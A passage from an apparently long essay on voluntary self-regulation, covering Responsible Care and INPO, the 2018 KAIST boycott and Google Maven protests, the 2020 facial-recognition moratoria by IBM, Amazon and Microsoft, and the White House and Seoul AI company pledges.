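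The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, members still scored worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The number of members in the sample rose only from 130 to 160.

Firms choose whether to join, which can distort the comparison in either direction. The programme will look worse than it is if the firms that join are those that find pollution hardest to cut, and better than it is if they already planned to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, try to solve this by looking for influences that push a company towards joining but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study.

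Suppose regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it must do some of the required work anyway. If Dow joins, its membership also covers its plant in Louisiana, where the New Jersey regulators have no power. Researchers can therefore use pressure on a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the company's own reasons for joining. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads between a company's plants, because the pressure in New Jersey would then reduce pollution in Louisiana even if membership had no effect.

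In an early draft covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership in the programme did not reduce pollution relative to plant size on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7–9% higher relative to plant size. Their final analysis, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of progress. The size of the estimate depends on the data and method, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

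The same two researchers reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. The estimate fell to 0.66 when they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. The results likely differ from those for pollution because an accident damages the company's own plant, staff and share price, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. Good advice may therefore be enough to help firms avoid accidents, while some outside pressure is needed to make them cut emissions that cost them little.

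### What auditors added

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would certify its members. That year the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported that the industry had responded to Lenox's research by saying a modern management system had replaced the old codes. Lenox agreed that the industry was becoming cleaner, but mainly credited public pressure and greater efficiency.

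Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete it by the end of 2007. The auditors check that a company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but they do not require it to meet any particular level of emissions, according to a 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado.

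Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), the published version of that study, compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certification may have had effects too small for these studies to detect. It also came late. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so members were promising little beyond what the law already required. The design was also weak, because a company with good procedures and high emissions could still pass.

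*Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that programme members had fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower. A facility's current performance does not trigger planned inspections, so members got this relief for belonging to the programme, however well they performed.

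### Nuclear inspectors with a regulator behind them

INPO's inspections were far more demanding. After the 2010 oil spill, the Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* described how inspectors visited each of 66 nuclear sites every 24 months and stayed for five or six weeks. Only 26 utilities ran the 104 reactors at those sites.

According to standard accounts, INPO's inspection teams include engineers borrowed from other utilities, who know how a reactor should be run. INPO grades each plant and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives when they meet. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums. A poor grade embarrasses an executive in front of the people best able to understand it and costs the company money, even though the public never sees it.

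The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed this system with its power to close plants. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The standard history of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), presents it as a success. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, suggest three reasons why INPO did better than Responsible Care: it had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC could punish those that ignored INPO. They propose that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in the outcome.

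The evidence that INPO succeeded is less rigorous than the evidence that Responsible Care failed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that almost all firms in a concentrated industry tend to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves researchers without a comparison group. Nuclear safety might have improved after Three Mile Island even without INPO, especially since regulators and the public were watching closely.

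Private inspection may also tempt a regulator to do less. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog group, makes this charge in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, which quotes an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If the NRC did less as a result, it weakened the threat that gave INPO much of its authority.

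Offshore oil shows what can happen when the body that sets safety standards also lobbies for the industry. The American Petroleum Institute did both, and company representatives told the oil spill commission that its standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any operator could meet. The US government had adopted many of those standards as regulations, so the regulations were weak too. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in US waters than in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both.

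### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

There are few frontier AI developers, as there were few nuclear utilities, so a joint inspectorate could visit them all. The public also struggles to judge how safely any one developer works, as it did with chemical companies. A disaster caused by one developer's model could therefore bring distrust and new restrictions to all of them.

It is less clear that smaller failures would hurt rivals. Users can switch chatbots easily, so a developer might gain customers from a competitor's scandal. Chemical firms could also win business after a rival's accident, but Barnett and King's figures show that in the years after Bhopal they still lost value overall. For AI, the effect on rivals may depend on whether people blame the company or the technology. If they blame the company, its rivals may benefit and have little reason to police it.

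Competition is a greater obstacle. Regulated utilities had little to lose by showing each other how to run a reactor safely, but AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. The Oil & Gas Journal described similar difficulties in copying INPO offshore, where companies would worry about exposing trade secrets and about antitrust law. Independent evaluators placed inside AI companies could ease the worry about trade secrets, because a developer would not have to open its systems to a rival's engineers. Developers would still face antitrust risk if they then agreed among themselves to punish whoever failed.

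AI also lacks anything like the Toxics Release Inventory. Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because the law made members and non-members report the same emissions in the same way. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Anyone measuring compliance with AI pledges has to rely largely on what companies choose to disclose, and companies that haven't signed may disclose very little.

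INPO could also turn to a regulator that was able to shut down a reactor. Private inspectors who found a serious breach of a voluntary AI commitment would need an insurer, a major customer or a government with separate powers to act on it.

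## Researchers' refusals over military AI at KAIST and Google in 2018

Skilled people can penalise an institution by refusing to work with it, even without a regulator's backing. AI researchers did this twice in the spring of 2018 over military projects. Academics abroad boycotted KAIST, a leading South Korean university, because it had opened a research centre with an arms company. Google employees petitioned and resigned over a Pentagon contract. Both institutions responded with a promise about weapons.

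### The boycott of KAIST

KAIST signed an agreement for an AI defence research centre with the arms maker Hanwha Systems in October 2017, according to KAIST's *History of Institute for Security Convergence*. The centre opened on 20 February 2018. In the Korea Times article *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, Jun (2018) described the partners as joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms. Jun reported that 25 KAIST researchers would work on four tasks: a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, aviation training and object tracking. The article mentioned AI-guided missiles and armed quadcopters only as general examples of autonomous weapons, but later coverage often presented them as the centre's projects.

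Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, in early March. Walsh waited two weeks for a reply and then proposed a boycott, fellow signatory Stuart Russell told Hsu for *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*. The *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) lists 56 signatories from 30 countries, none based in South Korea. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field.

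The signatories published the letter on 4 April. They said they would "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Until then, they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to its research.

KAIST answered within hours. In a statement to Times Higher Education, reported in *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears* (2018), Shin promised that the university would do no research on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control", repeating the letter's demand word for word. Walsh replied that this left some questions unanswered, and that he had heard the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. According to *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018), he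 and the other signatories still ended the boycott on 9 April, five days after announcing it.

KAIST gave up very little by making the promise. Park (2018) reported in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* that the university, while still under boycott, said it would keep working with Hanwha and doing defence research. Shin also denied that KAIST had ever intended to build such weapons. If that was true, the boycott led KAIST to state an existing policy publicly but did not change any research.

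### Google and Project Maven

Google signed a contract in September 2017 for Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in the Pentagon's drone footage. When Google's role became public in March 2018, employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the work and publish a policy stating that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

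More than 3,100 employees had signed the letter by 4 April, according to a New York Times count repeated in eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). *Google worker rebellion against military project grows* (2018) reported about 4,000 signatures by mid-May and said about a dozen employees were resigning. These totals come from press reports because the letter circulated inside the company. The petitioners also warned that Maven would make it harder for Google to attract and keep talented staff, according to Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018).

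On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. People at the meeting told the news site Gizmodo that she called the backlash terrible for the company, according to Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018).

Six days later Google published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons, any other technology whose main purpose or use was to injure people or directly help others do so, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

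Staff got less than they had asked for. Google did not cancel the contract, and Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, insisted that the company honoured its agreements. The new policy was much narrower than a ban on warfare technology and left Google free to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. Google could have argued that Maven complied, because software that labels objects in a video does not clearly have injury as its principal purpose. Greene described the project's aim as saving lives.

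The protest affected Google's other military business for a time. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract (Belfield 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*).

### Why both institutions gave way

Both groups made a specific demand of someone who could grant it. Shin could end the boycott with one statement, and Greene could end most of the protest by letting one contract expire. By contrast, a 2015 open letter signed by thousands of researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons, but only governments could agree to a ban, and they had not done so.

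The penalties also began at once and were large compared with the project at stake. The boycott over a single KAIST centre threatened the foreign collaborations of all the university's AI professors, about 60 people. Google faced resignations and hostile headlines while its contract still had months to run. Belfield adds that Google depends on the public using its services, which makes it more sensitive to bad publicity than a company like Palantir, a data-analysis firm that sells mainly to large clients.

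Above all, the people refusing were hard to replace. AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and estimates of their number worldwide ranged from 22,400 to 300,000. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said in 2019 that individual researchers had a lot of power because "there aren't enough researchers to go around". Belfield attributes the campaigns' success to this scarcity and to a shared culture among researchers, who read the same papers and attended the same conferences.

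Far more people threaten to resign over military AI than actually resign. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers in which 225 of 306 respondents opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons. Of these opponents, 75% said they would actively avoid the project if their employer decided to take on such work, and 42% (31% of all respondents) said they would resign or threaten to. The reported resignations at Google equaled about 0.3% of the number of people who signed the petition. However, managers could not know how many more would follow, and Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) reported in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that Google hoped to head off a rebellion.

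### What became of KAIST's assurance

Russell told Hsu that many signatories expected to have to monitor KAIST's work. There is no public sign that any of them did so systematically. Shin's assurance did not provide for an inspector or a progress report and did not define "meaningful human control". A serious check would also have required access to defence research that KAIST and Hanwha had strong reasons to keep confidential.

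This is a clear case of second-order free riding, because each of the 56 signatories could leave it to the others to check KAIST's promise. Checking would have taken months, compared with a few minutes to sign the letter, and would have brought less credit.

KAIST's military work grew in the following years. Its own history lists an agreement with the South Korean navy in May 2018, an army AI centre in March 2019 and a research laboratory for unmanned swarms in February 2021. Hanwha Systems stayed involved, agreeing in 2020 to fund and support AI research at the university, according to Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. In July 2025 KAIST joined a defence AI partnership organised by the company, according to Asia Economy's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*.

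None of this proves that KAIST broke its promise, since a person can supervise a swarm of drones or approve each target it selects. But outsiders can't tell whether KAIST kept it, and the researchers who could have renewed the boycott never had evidence to justify doing so.

### The end of Google's weapons promise

On 4 February 2025, six years and eight months after making its promise, Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. When Bloomberg asked why, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post published that day (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

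In that post, *Responsible AI*, Google said that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and international bodies now published their own standards. It also cited global competition for AI leadership. It argued that democracies should lead and that companies sharing their values should work with governments to support national security. Instead of keeping the fixed list, Google would weigh each project's benefits and risks and stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

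The post did not mention that Google had dropped its weapons promise, an omission that Senator Edward Markey raised in his *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions*. The post's general reasons may explain why Google wanted more freedom to take on defence work, but not why it could no longer rule out weapons in particular. The promise had mattered in 2018 because AI was already useful to armies.

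Staff objected, though much less forcefully than in 2018. In the *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025), the president of the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some employees of Google and its parent company, complained that Google had dropped the commitment without consulting employees. Popular posts on an internal message board mocked the decision, including one that showed Pichai searching for how to become a weapons contractor.

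Withdrawing a promise is different from breaking it. Google had said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach over time, and its principles did not require it to give notice or get anyone's consent. Critics could accuse it of abandoning its values, but they could not point to a specific forbidden project the way the Maven petitioners had pointed to a contract.

### Google's staff try again

In December 2025 Google announced that its Gemini models would power an AI service for all 3 million US defence personnel, according to the *AWU Statement on Google's Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025). In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement includes language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military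 contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, this language does not bind the Pentagon.

About 1,000 employees eventually signed a letter against the deal, a quarter of the number who had opposed Maven, and Google went ahead with it. Several of the conditions that had helped employees in 2018 had changed. Five other large technology companies had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had just penalised Anthropic for refusing them, so Google stood to lose more by meeting the staff's demand than it had in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining position and that Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff had once used to organise.

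Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit but might listen to a few stars, as he recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons. Dean publicly backed Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon. Turner resigned after Google signed its own deal. He does not think Dean used his full leverage against it, but says readers cannot verify his own accounts of private conversations.

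More resignations came in the autumn. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, left over its military contracts. The BBC spoke to several technology workers about the backlash, including some who had recently resigned from DeepMind, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

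Some of those who stayed are trying to form a union. On 12 November 2026, two British unions asked a government arbitration body to trigger a ballot at DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it respected employees' right to decide and had acted in good faith. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), published on 1 December before any vote had taken place, reported that the proposed union would cover 1,000 to 1,200 people and that its supporters want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds.

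In August 2018, two Google employees campaigning against a censored search engine for China complained that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". A right to refuse would address this problem. A union could object to each new contract without building a campaign from nothing.

### Whether the work moved to other contractors

An obvious objection to the Maven protest is that it changed who did the work without stopping it. The Pentagon continued Maven after Google left, and Palantir became its best-known contractor. By Belfield's reasoning, this moved the work from a company sensitive to public opinion to one much less so.

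In April 2018 the Tech Workers Coalition, an organisation of technology employees, also asked Microsoft, IBM and Amazon to refuse Pentagon contracts. Its petition had 199 signatures when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tech workers revolt* reported on it, compared with more than 3,000 on the letter inside Google. Outsiders had less to withhold from those companies than employees did, and no comparable revolt stopped the companies from competing for the work.

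The protest may still have delayed the Pentagon and deprived it of its preferred supplier. Belfield, writing in 2020, thought that activism had temporarily paused the relationship between the US military and technology companies, and perhaps complicated it permanently. Six years later, Google and most of its main rivals have accepted classified work, so the effect looks more temporary than permanent. Many of those who refused also had a more modest aim, to keep their own work out of weapons, and they can achieve that even if a rival takes the contract. But a refusal by one company's staff has limited effect beyond that, because the Pentagon goes without a technology only if every capable supplier refuses to provide it.

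## IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stop selling facial recognition to US police in 2020

On Monday 8 June 2020, IBM announced that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition software. On Wednesday Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and on Thursday Microsoft promised not to sell to US police departments until there was a national law on facial recognition. No law required these decisions, and the companies announced no joint agreement. The order of events suggests that each withdrawal put pressure on the next company. But all three faced the same nationwide protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, which could explain the timing just as well.

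### Two years of pressure on Amazon

Police use facial recognition to compare a suspect's face with a database of photographs. Critics feared mass surveillance and had evidence that face-analysis software was less accurate for some people than for others. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The least accurate program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

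In a follow-up a year later, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that IBM had halved its error rate for darker-skinned women to about 17%, and that Microsoft had cut its rate from about 21% to under 2%. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. Bad publicity had apparently pushed the named companies to improve their products, though a company can improve accuracy without giving up sales.

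Amazon disputed the research, arguing that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested face matching with Amazon's software, Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with other people's arrest photographs. Amazon also disputed this result (Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*).

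In its statement on the moratorium, the ACLU (2020) traces its campaign against Amazon to its discovery two years earlier that the company was selling Rekognition to police. In June 2018, police in Orlando, Florida, ended a trial of the software amid criticism from civil liberties groups and some Amazon investors, according to *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition* (Detrick, 2018).

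Amazon did not give way at first. In 2018 Andy Jassy, the head of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), told employees that he felt positive about Rekognition's value to all customers, including police. He was still defending police use in February 2020, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*. Amazon's shareholders voted down several proposals about Rekognition and surveillance on 27 May, two days after Floyd's death, but the company reversed its position two weeks later.

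### What each company promised

| | IBM, 8 June | Amazon, 10 June | Microsoft, 11 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operative words** | "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" | "a one-year moratorium on police use" | No sales "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights" |
| **Customers affected** | All | Police, without a definition | US police departments |
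| **Duration** | No end date | One year | Until the condition is met |
| **Exit condition** | None | None, but Amazon hoped Congress would act | A national law |
| **Business given up** | Little revenue | Unknown number of police users | No current US police customers |

IBM (2020) announced its withdrawal in a letter to five Democratic members of Congress. The withdrawal applied to all customers, but only to "general purpose" software, a term the letter did not define. IBM had already carried out the decision before it sent the letter. A representative said the company had decided over a period of months, had told its customers and would keep supporting existing ones as needed, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Reuters, citing CNBC, reported that the business had not earned significant revenue.

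Amazon's two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, exempted organisations that use the software to rescue trafficking victims or find missing children. It did not specify whether "police" included federal agencies such as the FBI. Six days later, in *Rep Gomez Letter to Jeff Bezos* (2020), Congressman Jimmy Gomez asked Amazon's chief executive how the company was applying the moratorium and complained that it had largely ignored the questions he had been asking for nearly two years.

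Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced its promise in an interview and said the company had no US police customers for its facial recognition software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Emails that the ACLU published the following week show that Microsoft had pitched the software to a federal agency, the Drug Enforcement Administration, between September 2017 and December 2018, and the agency tried it out. Microsoft would not say whether its promise covered federal law enforcement agencies, according to the ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System*.

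Each company chose terms that suited its own business. IBM had already stopped selling facial recognition and ruled it out altogether. Microsoft had no police sales and made an open-ended promise not to sell to police. Amazon, the only one known to be supplying US police at the time, promised to stop for only one year.

### Did the companies copy each other?

IBM's letter left Amazon and Microsoft more exposed to pressure. They were now two of the biggest companies known to offer the technology to police, as VentureBeat's *Microsoft won't sell police facial recognition until there's a national law* pointed out. Campaigners could ask why they would not do what IBM had just done. After Amazon paused sales to police, advocates turned to Microsoft and to Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police*.

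The case that a firm imitated its rivals is strongest for Microsoft. ID Tech Wire reported that Microsoft had turned down police sales before, but critics now wanted a firmer commitment. Microsoft would give up almost nothing by making a public promise, while silence would have left it the only one of the three that had not acted. Smith brought up IBM's decision when he announced Microsoft's, and he praised both rivals. IBM had also given up so little business that the chance to win it would not have offset the pressure on Microsoft to join.

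The rival explanation is that all three companies were reacting to the same event. Protests had been growing for two weeks, and the week before IBM's letter, the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that Buolamwini founded, had raised the issue of police use of facial recognition at the protests (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*).

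Democrats in Congress introduced the Justice in Policing Act on the same Monday as IBM's letter, which was addressed to sponsors of the bill. Consumer Reports noted that the bill would have barred police from running facial recognition on body-camera footage without a warrant. Amazon and Microsoft therefore learned on the same day that a rival had withdrawn and that Congress might legislate, so it is impossible to tell from the dates which of the two influenced them.

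Amazon's statement mentioned Congress but not IBM. It did not explain why the company was acting then, as Pisani (2020) observed in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*. The omission of IBM is weak evidence against imitation, since few companies would publicly credit a competitor for their own change of policy. If IBM really spent months on its decision, as it says, the protests can explain when and how it made the announcement, but not why it left the business.

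Dated internal records could settle much of this. A draft of Amazon's moratorium from before 8 June would suggest that the company was responding to the protests or the expected bill, while emails from that day asking how to respond to IBM would suggest that it was imitating IBM. Comparing other police suppliers would also help. The protests alone were probably enough if makers of other controversial police equipment withdrew products that June without any rival going first. If companies withdrew products only in markets where a well-known rival had already done so, the rival's example probably mattered.

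How long the companies kept their promises is another test of why they made them. If only public anger drove the promises, they should have weakened as the protests faded, but if each company feared being the odd one out, they should have held until one rival returned to the market, after which the others would have begun to abandon theirs.

Based on the available evidence, the protests best explain why the three companies acted in June 2020. IBM's decision probably helped prompt Microsoft to publicly commit to what it was already doing. It plausibly influenced Amazon too, but this is unproven.

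### Suppliers with no consumers to lose

US police could still buy facial recognition easily. Clearview AI, Ayonix, Cognitec and iOmniscient told CNN (2020) that they would keep selling to police, and several of their executives called their larger rivals' decisions political. The Japanese company NEC also kept selling to them. A Georgetown University researcher said that most police contracts belonged to companies the public had never heard of, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*.

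Clearview had 2,400 police customers in the United States and Canada and NEC had 20, according to the same Wall Street Journal reporting, cited in *Tech giants face off with police*. The French company Idemia worked with the New York police and the State Department. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist who had investigated police use of facial recognition in Europe, said he had never seen a police contract with Microsoft, Amazon or IBM, SecurityWeek reported.

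Like Palantir in the Maven case, these suppliers had little to fear from a boycott. Clearview had cancelled its private customers' accounts in May 2020, a month before the withdrawals, and kept only law enforcement and other government clients, according to SiliconANGLE's *Clearview AI will stop selling its facial recognition technology to private companies* (2020). Its remaining customers wanted the product that critics objected to. When Smith announced Microsoft's promise, he warned that responsible companies would not serve the country by leaving the market to those "not prepared to make a stand".

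Clearview was still selling to US government agencies in 2026. Pipitone reports in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* that police at Nashville's airport have used it since May 2020. Kimery (2026) found in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs was using it months before publishing a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations.

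Legal action threatens Clearview far more than bad publicity has. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company is contesting a fine from the UK's data protection regulator and arguing that an order to delete data could end its business.

Some police may soon be able to use facial recognition without buying it from a company. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement plans to give its facial recognition tool to thousands of police officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). A company's refusal to sell to police departments does not stop a federal agency from sharing a tool it already has.

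### What became of the promises

IBM was the first to test the limits of its pledge's wording. In 2023 it won a contract to run a biometric matching system for the British Home Office, worth £54.7 million over up to eight years. The fifth and final stage is facial matching for law enforcement, according to the Home Office's *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2023). The system searches for one face among many, which IBM had described in September 2020 as the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance or racial profiling, as Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*.

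IBM denied breaking its promise. A spokesman told Wilding that the system was not general-purpose, did not carry out mass surveillance and could not take in video, which scanning a crowd would typically require. Campaigners from Black Lives Matter UK and Amnesty International called the contract incompatible with what IBM had said in 2020. Both readings are possible because IBM never defined "general purpose", and a product built for one government can fall outside that term even if it does what critics most feared. According to TechSpot, IBM had by then removed its 2020 post on the subject from its website, apparently in early 2022.

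On 18 May 2021 Amazon extended its one-year moratorium "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). It did not explain why. The protests had subsided by then and Congress had passed no law, so Amazon may have been reluctant to be the first of the three companies to resume police sales. It may also have decided that the business was too small to be worth the criticism.

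But Amazon later described its moratorium more narrowly. In 2020 it had announced a moratorium on police use of its "facial recognition technology". In its 2022 proxy statement, it described a moratorium on police departments' use of one feature, face comparison, in criminal investigations. Amazon may have meant this from the start, but it did not say so in the first announcement.

The distinction mattered in January 2024, when FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition in a project called Tyr. Neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would say whether this included facial recognition. Amazon told Computer Weekly that it had not relaxed the moratorium and that Rekognition has many features unrelated to comparing faces. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* describes a separate dispute, in which a former employee suing Amazon in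 Britain alleges that it sold Rekognition's biometric services to UK police. Amazon denies this.

The moratorium still appears in the AWS service terms of May 2026, with an exception for missing persons. Under the same terms, any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations must meet conditions that include staff training and public disclosure. The terms define such an agency as a government body whose main purpose is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. The FBI appears to fit that definition but is not clearly a "police department", so the terms may allow federal use that a casual reader of the 2020 announcement would have assumed was prohibited.

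Microsoft did the most to turn its promise into rules for customers. From June 2022, customers had to register and get approval before using its software to identify or verify faces, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022). In May 2024 it added a ban on facial recognition by US police to the terms of its Azure OpenAI service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. The first version omitted the words "for facial recognition purposes" and so barred US police from the whole service until Microsoft corrected what it called a mistake, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition*.

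Microsoft's current rules go beyond its 2020 promise in one respect, because they forbid law enforcement anywhere in the world from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Microsoft had already refused such a request from a Californian police department, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. But its code of conduct bars only "state or local" police in the United States from using facial recognition in general, so that ban doesn't cover federal agencies. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* also lets law enforcement use the software to help prosecute a suspect who is already in custody, if a government authority has specifically approved it.

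These terms let Microsoft cut off a customer who breaks them, but they give outsiders no way to hold Microsoft to its promise. The condition Microsoft set for ending the promise has helped do that. Congress has not passed the national law that Microsoft asked for, so the company cannot resume police sales without openly breaking its promise.

Neither public anger nor coordination among the firms explains this record well. Amazon and Microsoft kept their promises after the protests ended, so public anger at the time cannot be the only reason the promises lasted. The companies also kept their bans in place after IBM took the Home Office contract, as both confirmed to Wilding's investigation. A better explanation may be that neither company seems to have given up much police business by keeping its promise.

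## Pledges made at the White House and in Seoul, 2023 to 2026

In 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft decided separately what to promise and when. A government can instead bring rivals together to make the same promise on the same day, so that no company has to go first. The White House did this in July 2023 and again in September 2026, and the British and South Korean governments did it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

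| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 7 companies in July 2023, 8 more that September, Apple in July 2024 | 16 companies in May 2024, 4 more later | 6 companies |
| **Content** | Eight commitments on testing, security, reporting and research | A published safety framework with limits on severe risks | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |
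| **Deadline** | None, though the companies agreed to start immediately | February 2025 for the framework | None at first, then December 2026 and January 2027 for the first steps |
| **Who checks** | Nobody | The companies themselves | An auditor that each company hires, with a federal working group overseeing the accord |

### Eight promises to the Biden administration

The first signatories, in July 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they made eight commitments:

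1. Have people inside and outside the company test models for dangerous capabilities and other risks.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, from theft.
4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them.
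7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Support AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier then set by systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that stayed slightly behind its rivals could therefore sign without the promise ever applying to its models. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

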